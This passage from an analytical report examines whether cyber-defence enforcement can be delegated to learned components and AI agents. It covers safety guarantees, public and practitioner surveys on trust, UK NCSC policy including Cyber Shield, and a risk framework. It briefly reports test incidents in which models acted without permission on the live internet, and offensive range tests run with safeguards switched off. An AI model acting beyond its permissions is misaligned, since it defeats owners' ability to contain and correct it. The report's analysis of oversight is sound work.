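| Constrained reinforcement learning | Average cost stays within the budget | Training finds a policy that meets the budget, and conditions stay the same | Silva: restore budget broken in 0.3% of simulated games, but in 13.8% with another design |
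| Learning within verified plans | Policy meets stated safety requirements | The simplified model is right about whatever affects safety | None from Riley, whose cases involve navigation |
| Certified robustness | Verdict on a given file survives every change of a stated kind | The attacker makes only changes of that kind | Mathematical argument; the additions that fooled Cylance's product show how large real changes can be |
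| Monotonic detector | Adding features never lowers the malice score | The attacker cannot hide or remove features, and additions cannot reduce any feature | Mathematical argument; it applies to additions like those used on Cylance's product |
| Conformal prediction | True label is kept with probability at least 1 − α | New data are exchangeable with old data | Mathematical argument; other ways of spotting doubtful malware verdicts did not always stay reliable |
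| Behaviour tree | Parts run in a written order, and each has a fixed set of actions | The code follows the tree; the learned choices have no guarantee | Potteiger and colleagues: −19.56 against −32.03 when a simulated attacker changed strategy |
| Monitor for unfamiliar situations | At the lenient setting, flags any turn absent from the recordings | The attack changes what the responder observes | Samaddar and colleagues: false alarms in 0.1% to 1.5% of simulated games; no detection rate given |
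| Test-time policy shaping | Each action is at least α times as likely as under the second policy | The scoring rule favours actions that really protect the servers | Mujtaba and colleagues: less damage to chosen servers on 16 and 61 simulated machines, sometimes at a very high cost elsewhere |

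## Surveys, interviews and experiments on willingness to delegate

An owner who has capped, shielded and tested a learned component still has to decide whether to let it act unattended. Researchers have asked the public, students, military cadets, experts and security staff related questions. The experiments used forecasts and pictures of aircraft. None measured whether people would let software suspend an account or isolate a machine, so they are indirect evidence about enforcement, but they show how people react to a machine's mistakes and to claims about its reliability.

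### Public support for autonomous cyber defence

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys of representative samples of 1,000 US adults in 2018 and 2020. Respondents rated their support for four autonomous technologies from 1 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly supportive). For cyber defence, respondents imagined full delegation, in which automated responses to attacks "require no input from humans to operate after activation".

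| Technology | Average support, 2018 | Average support, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |

Cyber defence ranked first in 2018 and third in 2020, after the largest fall of the four. But the top three scores in 2020 were within 0.05 points of each other, so their order means little. The middle of the scale is 2.5, so the average respondent was close to neutral in both years. People were slightly less willing to use autonomous cyber defence themselves than to support it in general, and their willingness to use it also fell, from 2.46 to 2.23.

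Fear of accidents doesn't seem to explain the fall. Respondents' average level of concern about cyber defence was the same in both years. It was close to "very concerned", although none of the four technologies worried them less.

In 2020, Horowitz and colleagues also measured respondents' familiarity with AI on a scale from 0 to 5. Respondents gained points for using AI at home or at work, for using it to choose music or films, and for correctly answering two questions about machine learning. Those more familiar with AI gave more support to autonomous vehicles, surgery and cyber defence, but not to autonomous weapons. The paper reports that support for cyber defence was 6 per cent higher at high familiarity than at low familiarity. Its regression table shows a rise of 0.06 points for each step on the familiarity scale, which would add up to 0.3 points across the full scale.

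Respondents' experience of using AI affected their support for using it in cyber defence more than their understanding of it did. Correct answers to the two knowledge questions had no significant effect on that support, though Horowitz and colleagues suspect the questions were too hard. The result therefore doesn't show that people who know how learned components fail are more willing to delegate to them.

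Having already delegated a task to other people may also make someone more willing to delegate it to a machine. Among respondents who had never used a ridesharing app, 42 per cent supported autonomous vehicles, compared with over 60 per cent of those who had. The researchers expected more support for autonomous surgery than for autonomous vehicles for the same reason, but they did not find it. On that reasoning, people should also readily accept autonomous cyber defence, since most already leave cyber defence to specialists, but this prediction may fail too.

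The question about cyber defence did not mention machine learning or the possibility of being wrongly locked out. Some respondents may have pictured a fixed firewall rule, and others a program that could close a bank account. The answers also predate today's language-model agents and all the public failures described earlier, so they are a poor guide to opinion in 2026.

### Losing confidence after an error

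Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a person's judgement to a program's, even when the program is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied it in five experiments with 2,367 participants (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015).

In the first experiment, 361 people predicted how well past business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data. One group saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, a second made 15 predictions of their own and saw how far off they were, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next ten predictions or their own would determine a payment of up to $10.

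People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though its predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less likely to rely on themselves.

The pattern was the same when participants ranked US states by the number of departing air passengers, a task in which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even these people were generally less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. In one experiment this difference was too small to be statistically reliable, but it reappeared in a repeat of the experiment with more than 1,000 people.

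Unpredictability does not easily explain why participants who watched the model make 15 predictions used it less than those who watched none. Watching gave them a better idea of how far the model would miss, so it had become more predictable to them. Their confidence in the model had fallen, which accounted for part of the drop in use. A security team might react similarly after a detector wrongly isolates the finance director's laptop, and switch off automatic isolation even if the team's own analysts make more mistakes than the detector.

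Rejecting an algorithm is an error only if the algorithm is better than the alternative. The model in these experiments was always better, but a security team may not know whether its detector or its analysts make fewer mistakes. In the earlier company example, where about 1 per cent of alarms were genuine, a team would be right not to let every alarm suspend an account. The participants also had time to make their own predictions, while an analyst facing a fast attack often does not.

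*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three further experiments with paid forecasting tasks, in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly. In cyber defence, a person who adjusted each proposed action would be giving human approval, with the usual loss of speed. An owner could keep the speed by instead setting the detector's threshold, a cap on isolations or a list of exempt machines in advance. That might give a similar feeling of control, but changing a setting beforehand is different from correcting a forecast. A small adjustment may also make an owner comfortable without making the component any easier to predict.

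### Accepting advice too readily

People can also rely on a machine too much, which is called automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice, which was right in some rounds and wrong in others, and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

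Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people become overconfident about AI when they know a little about it, and recognise its limits as they learn more.

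The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because changing an answer was sometimes right. There is also little data at the expert end, since only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The experiment doesn't establish that people with a moderate interest in AI would make more errors than others when supervising an automated defence, though recruiting them for that job might still be a mistake.

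Describing the AI as extensively tested made participants change their answers only about 1.7 percentage points more often. Their confidence in their own ability seemed to matter more. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores.

The promise of extensive testing made less difference than it should have if doubts about the AI's reliability were the main reason people were reluctant to delegate. But the promise was a single sentence with no error rate, and people with little trust in AI largely disregarded it. A security team that had watched a detector run for six months with enforcement switched off would have much better evidence of its reliability.

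### Too little trust and too much

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants of similar age from the earlier experiment who had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

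The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. But the cadets failed to follow correct advice about as often as the comparison group did, in 44.4 per cent of rounds compared with 45.1 per cent.

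The last two figures probably exaggerate distrust. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Judging by the number of rounds analysed, the analysis also appears to include some in which correct advice matched a correct first answer, so there was nothing to change. The finding that the cadets were less likely to accept wrong advice is more reliable.

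The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. The comparison group did so in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test this. The cadets also took part three years later, more of them were men, and they were better at identifying aircraft during practice. The researchers adjusted for sex and practice scores when they estimated how often people followed wrong advice.

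The same analyst can trust a detector too little when it raises an alarm and too much when it doesn't, because trust depends on which errors the analyst sees. An analyst who handles thousands of false alarms will learn to doubt alarms. But a missed attack produces no alarm, so the analyst may go on assuming that a computer with no alarms hasn't been compromised. The aircraft experiments measured only mistakes made in response to advice, so they provide no evidence about excessive trust when there is no alarm.

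A component that is nearly always right can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 200 correct isolations in a row may not look closely at the next one, which could cut off the domain controller that handles everyone's logins. Human approval may therefore be least effective for the components that owners have good reason to trust.

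Both errors have led to deaths in military operations. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to errors in automated tracking and identification and partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

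### What experts asked for in 2023

The 2023 study by CSET and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is now mainly of historical interest, because it focused on reinforcement learning and came before most work on language-model agents. The two institutes interviewed 23 people from government, universities, defence research and the private sector, as well as legal experts, in the UK, the US and Australia. From these interviews they drew six requirements for putting an autonomous defence into service:

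- Adaptability: it copes with changes in the threats it faces.
- Auditability: it records its decisions and the reasons for them, so that people can review them later.
- Directability: operators can redirect it or shut it down.
- Observability: operators receive enough information to know what is happening and how well the system is performing.
- Security: attackers cannot steal or take over the system or its agents.
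- Transferability: it works on real networks that differ from the one it trained on.

Predictability is not listed explicitly, but adaptability and transferability concern whether the system will behave well in conditions its designers did not reproduce. Auditability and directability help owners manage a system that sometimes surprises them. The experts therefore did not require operators to foresee every action. Most saw partial autonomy as a necessary step before full autonomy.

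Interviews with 23 people can show which concerns experts have, but not how common they are. Some of the requirements also remain hard to meet. Potteiger and colleagues showed this for adaptability in 2026, using trained attackers.

Another common proposal is to make systems explain their decisions. Revell (2023), in *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, describes work on this in a UK defence research programme, which expects explanations to make users more willing to accept autonomous decisions. One project built a model that users could question about its verdicts on possible malicious insiders. The interface was clear, but the model was poor at telling them from innocent staff. Revell warns against mistaking a good explanation for a good verdict when evaluating a system. Kahn and colleagues also note research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or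 too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An organisation that judged explanations by how many users accepted the system's decisions could end up favouring explanations that persuade users to accept wrong ones.

### What security staff report

Recent surveys of security staff are closer to the subject, though they too mostly record opinions. In a 2026 survey by SANS, a company that trains security professionals, practitioners' main concerns about AI were transparency (40 per cent) and the effectiveness of commercial products (38 per cent). Leaders were more concerned about effectiveness and data handling (42 per cent each).

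Leaders were also more likely than practitioners to report a formal programme for managing AI risk (half did, compared with 36 per cent of practitioners). SANS suggests that some programmes may exist mainly on paper, or that the two groups understand "formal" differently. Either way, a manager's description of how an organisation controls its automated defences may not match what happens in practice.

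Trust also depends on the task. OODA Loop's *The best defense against AI attacks* quotes Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, on survey results showing that practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats or rank weaknesses by urgency. They are far less comfortable letting it confirm that an alarm is genuine or judge whether unusual behaviour is malicious. Teams that use AI described false positives, difficulty with new threats, and confident but wrong answers as routine problems.

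This distinction is sensible. If AI ranks a weakness too low, staff may fix it a week late, but if it wrongly confirms an attack, an automatic response may follow within seconds. Confirming alarms and judging unusual behaviour are also the tasks most affected by rare attacks and changing networks. However, the results cover judgements, not actions. Someone who lets AI confirm an alarm might not let it isolate the machine, while someone who generally won't rely on AI to confirm alarms might still let it isolate laptops, because staff can easily reverse that.

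### Stated support and actual delegation

An organisation can delegate enforcement without anyone there deciding to, as happened to the analysts in Enriquez's case and to the writer whose organisation received the MACE feature. These people might have said in a survey that they would not let software lock accounts, even though their own systems were already doing it. What organisations delegate may therefore depend more on vendors' default settings than on staff attitudes.

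The opposite can also happen, when managers approve of automation in principle but staff leave it switched off for fear of being blamed for an outage. Researchers could measure both gaps by comparing people's answers with their organisation's settings and logs. Logs showing that staff reduced the system's authority after a visible mistake would suggest that the effect Dietvorst and colleagues found in forecasting also occurs in security teams.

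Citizens' answers are even further removed from the decision to delegate. The Americans whom Horowitz and colleagues surveyed gave opinions on a technology without responsibility for a network or information about error rates. An official who authorises blocking across a country has to consider who will lose service, who can restore it and who is liable, and may work from written criteria such as those of the NCSC. Public support could make that official's decision easier to defend, but it cannot show that the people affected would accept being cut off by mistake.

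None of these studies isolates the effect of unpredictability on willingness to delegate. An experiment could do so by offering security staff two detectors with the same error rate. One would make mistakes only on a known type of file, which staff could exclude from automatic action, while the other's mistakes would follow no pattern that anyone could describe. If staff gave the first detector more authority, unpredictability would be making them less willing to delegate. If they gave both the same authority, the number of errors would probably matter more to them than knowing where the errors fall.

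## What governments have written and built

Some of the officials who would have to authorise such blocking have published their reasoning, mostly since the spring of 2026. They agree that attacks are getting faster but disagree about how far defensive systems can safely act on their own. The UK's NCSC is planning a national system of defensive agents while warning organisations not to rely on such agents yet.

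### How fast attacks have become

In April 2026, the UK's security minister, Jarvis, said the country could not fight "a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy" (*Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026). His main example was Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems during testing, including some critical flaws that human experts and older tools had missed for more than twenty years.

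Speed matters to defenders at two points. Once a flaw becomes public, defenders need to install a fix before attackers first exploit the flaw. Once an intruder is inside, they need to detect and contain the intrusion before it causes serious damage, and at this point automatic isolation may be faster than a human analyst.

The time available to install fixes was already shrinking before today's AI agents existed. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, but five days in 2023. A company that tested every patch for two weeks was therefore already too slow by 2023.

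In July 2026 the NCSC said that some of an attacker's work, such as reconnaissance and finding weaknesses, now took minutes instead of weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. The whole attack shortens by a smaller factor. If an attacker spends two weeks preparing and three days inside the network, cutting the preparation to ten minutes reduces the total from 17 days to about three. The defender still has three days to notice the intruder, but the attacker can now prepare far more attacks, so analysts may face several intrusions at once.

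AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, to measure what models can do once they start an attack. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended range called The Last Ones. It has since built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run.

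These results show a large gain in capability, but a pass rate doesn't measure how quickly a model gets through a network. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and the simulated network was not a perfect copy of a live company network. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, added that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

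In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December 2026, Haigh used the tests to advise organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running. A deadline in hours still leaves time for human approval and for a gradual release, such as the two-hour trial on 1 per cent of computers that would have limited the CrowdStrike outage. The NCSC did not ask for fixes within seconds, which would rule out both.

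### Whether attacks have increased

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the most advanced AI could transform both attack and defence within months. Three months later, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

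The NCSC's figures for the year to 31 August 2026 fit that account. It received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Jarvis had said in April that the NCSC handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents "last year". If the NCSC counted them the same way both times, the number fell by more than half while the models were improving quickly. But a change of definition could explain some or all of the difference.

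By late November this evidence was out of date. The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had used "agentic offensive frameworks" against organisations in several sectors. These programs, written for authorised security tests, let a language model operate ordinary hacking tools. Artex attracted the most attention, and attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

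The phrase "a marked rise" gives no figure, and some of the increase may reflect how easy these attacks are to notice. The NCSC described the frameworks as fast, cheap and exhaustive, but also noisy. An attacker who tries every way into a network triggers more alerts than one who logs in with a stolen password. The NCSC warned that later frameworks might be quieter.

Soon afterwards, on 27 November, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays UK benefits and pensions, announced disruption to some of its online services. It later confirmed an attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the prime minister told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. Investigators had not established how the attack worked, and the government had not identified the tools. Benefit payments continued as normal.

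The autumn's evidence therefore supports the claim that attackers are working faster and more often, but it gives less support to delegating enforcement to learned components. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC's November post on these attacks, emphasises weaknesses that organisations already know how to close. None was new, and the NCSC thought that basic good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. A written rule that blocks an address after it has probed 500 pages in a minute would also stop many noisy attacks, and its owner could say in advance whom it might block.

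Other attacks are harder to handle with simple rules. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began through phishing, the misuse of valid accounts, remote-access services, or weaknesses in public-facing software. An intruder who misuses a valid account looks like an employee, and the obvious automatic response, suspending the account, also locks out the real employee who needs it.

### What Cyber Shield is meant to do

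Jarvis promised in April that the government would build defences able to find and address vulnerabilities autonomously, "at a speed and scale no human can match". In May the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, said her agency had drawn up a blueprint. The system would use AI agents to protect energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance, with a plan to have it running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*. The NCSC published more detail in July but gave no timeline, as The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* notes.

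The plan pairs "red" agents, which probe systems for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which defend those systems in real time. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists six functions that the NCSC considers necessary, only some of which involve enforcement actions.

| Function | What it means for enforcement |
|---|---|
| Reliable, explainable AI that can safely make significant changes in real time | Every other automatic change depends on it |
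| Federated agents that cooperate securely, for national operations or under one organisation's control | Determines who can give an agent orders |
| Automated discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities | A repair can interrupt the service it is meant to protect |
| Sharing insight between organisations to detect and contain threats | Containment may cut off machines or accounts |
| Automated scanning of critical UK address ranges, with national analysis | None directly, because scanning only produces findings |
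| Rapid national mitigation, such as blocking known malicious domains | Affects everyone whose traffic passes through the filter |

Automated scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, and the NCSC acknowledged that some functions need significant research progress. National blocking has a smaller forerunner in a service the NCSC has offered public bodies since 2017, which blocks lookups of internet addresses on a list of malicious ones. The final step, applying a list, is therefore ordinary technology. Cyber Shield's harder problem is letting agents decide what goes on the list and apply it across the country within minutes.

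Sharing insight could spread mistakes as fast as warnings. Suppose an agent at one hospital wrongly concludes that a server supplying software updates is malicious, and 500 other organisations automatically block whatever the agent reports. They all stop receiving updates from that server, including security patches. Requiring reports from two organisations before anyone blocks an address would help little if both use the same model, because it may make the same mistake at each.

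The NCSC intends the agents to work within limits that the system's owner, a government body or a regulator may set. These authorities can disagree. For example, a national team may want to block an address immediately, while a water company knows that its pumps report to a server at that address. The company's objection is useful only if someone hears it before the block takes effect, so a system that acts within seconds would need a list of exemptions in advance.

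Security companies welcomed the idea but questioned how soon it would work. Michael Adjej of Illumio told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching would keep many organisations from defending themselves at machine speed. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said that weak passwords and poor configuration often cause breaches, and that an AI agent might not flag these as technical flaws. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked who would act on the findings, a fair question given that agents in the UK trial produced possible findings faster than people could check them. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of Forescout supports the plan but warns that in hospitals or industrial control systems the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. All four work for companies that sell security services, so they have an interest in how the government spends its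 money.

The 2026 Budget gave Cyber Shield £60 million for a first phase, including a £25 million fund for UK companies, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The government will study whether to create a regulatory sandbox, an arrangement for deploying new technology under relaxed or adapted rules. A separate £70 million will pay for a centre at the NCSC that looks for exposed systems. James Mackay, who runs the training company MetaCompliance, said it is not yet publicly known when the tools will arrive or how far they will act without human oversight.

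NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), part of its annual review, describes a programme to build agents for detection, analysis and response. So at the end of 2026 it is a funded development programme that incorporates some existing scanning. It isn't evidence that a government has found autonomous enforcement safe enough to use. The UK's older Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, which produced the PrimAITE simulator, is a research programme.

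### Why the NCSC thinks defence is harder to automate

The NCSC also published the most careful official argument against rapid delegation, *One does not simply defend agentically*, in September 2026. Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, opens the paper with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political.

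Martin sets out Chismon's two main points. The first is that an attacker's program can usually detect whether it has succeeded, because the exploit works or the malware contacts its owner. Automated tools do well with such clear signals, but defence often has no clear success state. The second is that defensive actions happen on the live system that the defender wants to protect, so a failed one can do damage, whereas a failed attack may simply achieve nothing. A patch can take down the VPN that staff use to work remotely, and a new firewall rule can stop a business process. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

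The first point helps explain why designers of trained responders have to rely on proxy rewards, with results like the frequent restores in CAGE 2. But the missing signal makes it hard to train or evaluate any defender, human or machine. When an analyst isolates a laptop and nothing further happens, the analyst may have stopped an intruder or inconvenienced a colleague for no reason. An experienced analyst may know things that no sensor records, such as that the finance team closes its books today, but this is an advantage only if the analyst has that knowledge and enough time to apply it.

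Chismon's second point is stronger for some actions than for others. He writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's computers and a defensive mistake that does the same. The downtime may be equal, but the company can usually reverse its own block, while encrypted or stolen data may be unrecoverable. That difference can justify accepting many needless interruptions to prevent an attack, as in the hospital example.

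Some defensive work also gives a clear signal of whether it succeeded and doesn't touch a live system. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the NCSC recognises this about penetration testing, where people attack a system with its owner's permission, and about searching for vulnerabilities. Developers can try a repair on a copy, check that the known attack fails and run their usual tests before release. An error may waste time or leave a flaw in place, but it doesn't immediately disconnect anyone.

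Chismon recommends starting with tasks in which AI advises a person, such as summarising reports about attackers. For tasks in which AI acts directly, he wants research into proving deterministically that supposedly low-risk actions are low risk. He asks, for example, whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect, and whether it could examine a program's machine code and identify every network connection the program could make.

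The first proof would be hard to provide from logs alone, because logs cannot rule out rare events that they don't cover. Suppose 90 days of records show that a payroll server contacts only three addresses, and an agent blocks all the others. If the server also contacts the tax authority once a year, the block will cause no trouble until that day.

Examining the program is more promising, because its code also contains the instructions for the yearly connection. But the program may read an address from a settings file or receive it from another server, so the analysis has to include those sources. When the analysis cannot determine an address, it is safest to assume that the program might contact anything, in which case the proof fails and the agent should not block. Such research could give shields the accurate models they need, at least for a few well-understood servers.

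### The five criteria applied to two actions

Chismon's post also offers a framework for judging the risk of automating an action by its reach (how many people or systems it affects), impact (how badly it affects them), criticality (how important those systems are), predictability (how well anyone can foresee the result) and reversibility (how easily someone can undo it).

The table applies the criteria to isolating an office laptop for 15 minutes and to blocking an internet domain across a country. A domain is a name, such as example.org, that computers look up to find a server, and blocking it makes the lookup fail.

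| Criterion | Isolate an office laptop | Block a domain nationally |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One machine and its user | Everyone whose provider applies the block |
| Impact | The user loses calls, email and shared files | Websites and any programs that use the domain stop working |
| Criticality | Usually low, but high if the user is running a hospital's emergency response | May include essential services that nobody has linked to the domain |
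| Predictability | The effect is well known; the choice of laptop may not be | The lookup always fails; its consequences elsewhere are hard to trace |
| Reversibility | Access returns automatically, but lost time does not | Officials can quickly remove the entry, but computers may remember the failed lookup for longer |

Isolating a laptop is the better action to delegate. The organisation that owns the laptops can cap how many are isolated, exempt staff who handle emergencies and measure how often analysts reverse the decision. A learned detector may pick the wrong laptop, but the organisation knows the most harm that one mistake is likely to do.

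A mistaken national block can do great harm even if such mistakes are rare. If two million people depend on a domain and lose it for 30 minutes, they lose a million hours of access in total. Wrongly isolating a laptop cuts its user off for 15 minutes, so it would take four million such mistakes to lose as many hours. This measure ignores what people were doing, which could make either case worse.

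It also matters whether specialists or software decide which domains to block. If specialists have confirmed that a domain spreads malware, software can block it without making a new judgement. Suppose instead that a learned detector examines a million new domains a day, nearly all of them harmless, and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of the harmless ones. It would cause about 100 wrongful blocks a day. Letting software apply a confirmed list is therefore a different delegation from letting a detector compile the list, even though the filter does the same thing in both cases.

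Officials could make the national block safer by testing it on a small part of the network first, letting entries expire and exempting heavily used domains. But the exemption would give attackers a reason to put malware on exempt file-sharing sites, so officials would need a narrower action for those sites, such as asking the operator to remove one file.

Averaging the five criteria into a single score would be a mistake. Wiping a factory's only control server has a tiny reach and a fully predictable effect, but its impact, criticality and irreversibility should be enough to require approval. The owner should also judge a responder by the worst action it can take, not its usual one, so a responder that normally isolates laptops but has permission to wipe servers should be judged by the risk of wiping servers.

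### Official advice on using agents

Governments have also published general advice on AI agents, which covers defensive agents too. Cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), and the NCSC published a summary in May. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC warned of unpredictable behaviour and of agents with access to too many systems. Problems become harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions.

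The NCSC advised organisations deploying AI agents to start with "tightly bounded pilots using clearly defined tasks". It said they should decide before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. It also advised giving the agent the least access it needs for the shortest possible time, preferably through temporary credentials, and never giving it unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems.

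These rules are hard to reconcile with defence. An agent that must contain an intruder anywhere needs the power to isolate any machine and disable any account, which is the power an intruder wants. An organisation can reduce the conflict by granting access for each incident. An alert about one laptop might give the agent ten minutes' permission to isolate that laptop and nothing else. Someone who took over the agent would then gain little, but the program that grants permissions would become a more valuable target. An attacker could also still get a machine wrongly isolated by faking the alert.

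The NCSC also considers an agent "not ready for deployment" if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. This condition makes more sense if understanding an action means knowing what it does and whether it fits the task, because no current large model would qualify if the owner had to trace why the model chose the action. A security team can understand an order to isolate a laptop in this sense without being able to explain the calculation behind it.

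In August 2026, after the test incidents in which models acted without permission on the live internet, the NCSC added interim advice while it prepared formal guidance. The NCSC advised organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, because the possible impact of a malfunction grows with autonomy, as DIGIT reports. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) adds that organisations should not rely on the safety features inside the model. This supports putting permissions, caps and shields in code separate from the model.

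Heaton describes three levels, in which a person acts on the agent's suggestions (human in the loop), approves each of its steps (on the loop) or leaves it to act alone (out of the loop). Many other writers use "on the loop" to mean that a person supervises the agent rather than approving each step, so a contract or policy should state in plain words who must approve which action.

The NCSC also told organisations to run agents in a sandbox that controls what they can communicate with, to make their activity easy for outsiders to identify, and to be able to halt them immediately. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* gives these as general rules, but each is useful in cyber defence. A clear label on every automatic restriction would have helped the analysts in Enriquez's case, who mistook Defender's actions for an intruder's. A sandbox can let a defensive agent send isolation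 orders to one management server and block contact with any other machine.

An emergency stop is less useful on its own, because an isolation as fast as the one at QNET would probably finish before anyone pressed the button. Stopping a defensive agent during an attack may leave the network exposed, so owners also need a simpler fallback.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded to the same incidents by asking for real-time oversight and plans for unexpected behaviour. He said that detecting problems after the event would not be enough. Software can oversee a system in real time at any speed, but people can do so only if the system acts slowly or waits for them.

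The prime minister made a broader demand in November, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Cyber Shield could meet this demand if control includes setting limits on an agent and being able to shut it down, but not if humans must approve every action, because the NCSC's vision includes agents that defend systems without necessarily needing human intervention. The Budget that funded Cyber Shield also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to rogue agents, but this does not settle which kind of control is required.

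### The United States, the EU, NATO and China

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the best-known American rule on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Its January 2023 edition excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so the directive's special review of new autonomous weapons does not apply to a program that defends a network. Other laws and orders still govern military cyber operations.

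DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has supported automated cyber defence for more than a decade. In its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, competing programs found and repaired flaws without human help. Its later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, asked teams to do similar work on open-source software using language models. In both contests, the organisers could test whether a repaired program resisted an attack and still worked, which provided the success signal that Chismon finds missing from most live defence. DARPA's CASTLE programme is closer to the enforcement problem because it trains agents to defend simulated networks. All three are research, and none shows that the Pentagon has delegated enforcement on its working networks.

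The EU regulates AI according to how it is used. Its 2024 AI Act imposes extra duties on some safety components in critical infrastructure, but a recital, part of the act's introductory explanation, says that components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. A tool that only isolates infected machines would therefore not face those duties as a safety component, even in a power company, though other EU rules may still apply to it.

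In 2021, NATO's members adopted principles for military AI, including governability, which requires that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is close to the NCSC's advice to keep a means of halting agents, and both are weaker when the harmful action takes only seconds. Chinese officials have also expressed alarm about frontier AI. Martin lists the country's top intelligence official among those with concerns similar to the Five Eyes', but we can't tell from a shared fear of attacks how much enforcement China would delegate to prevent them.

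## Legal and ethical arguments about delegated enforcement

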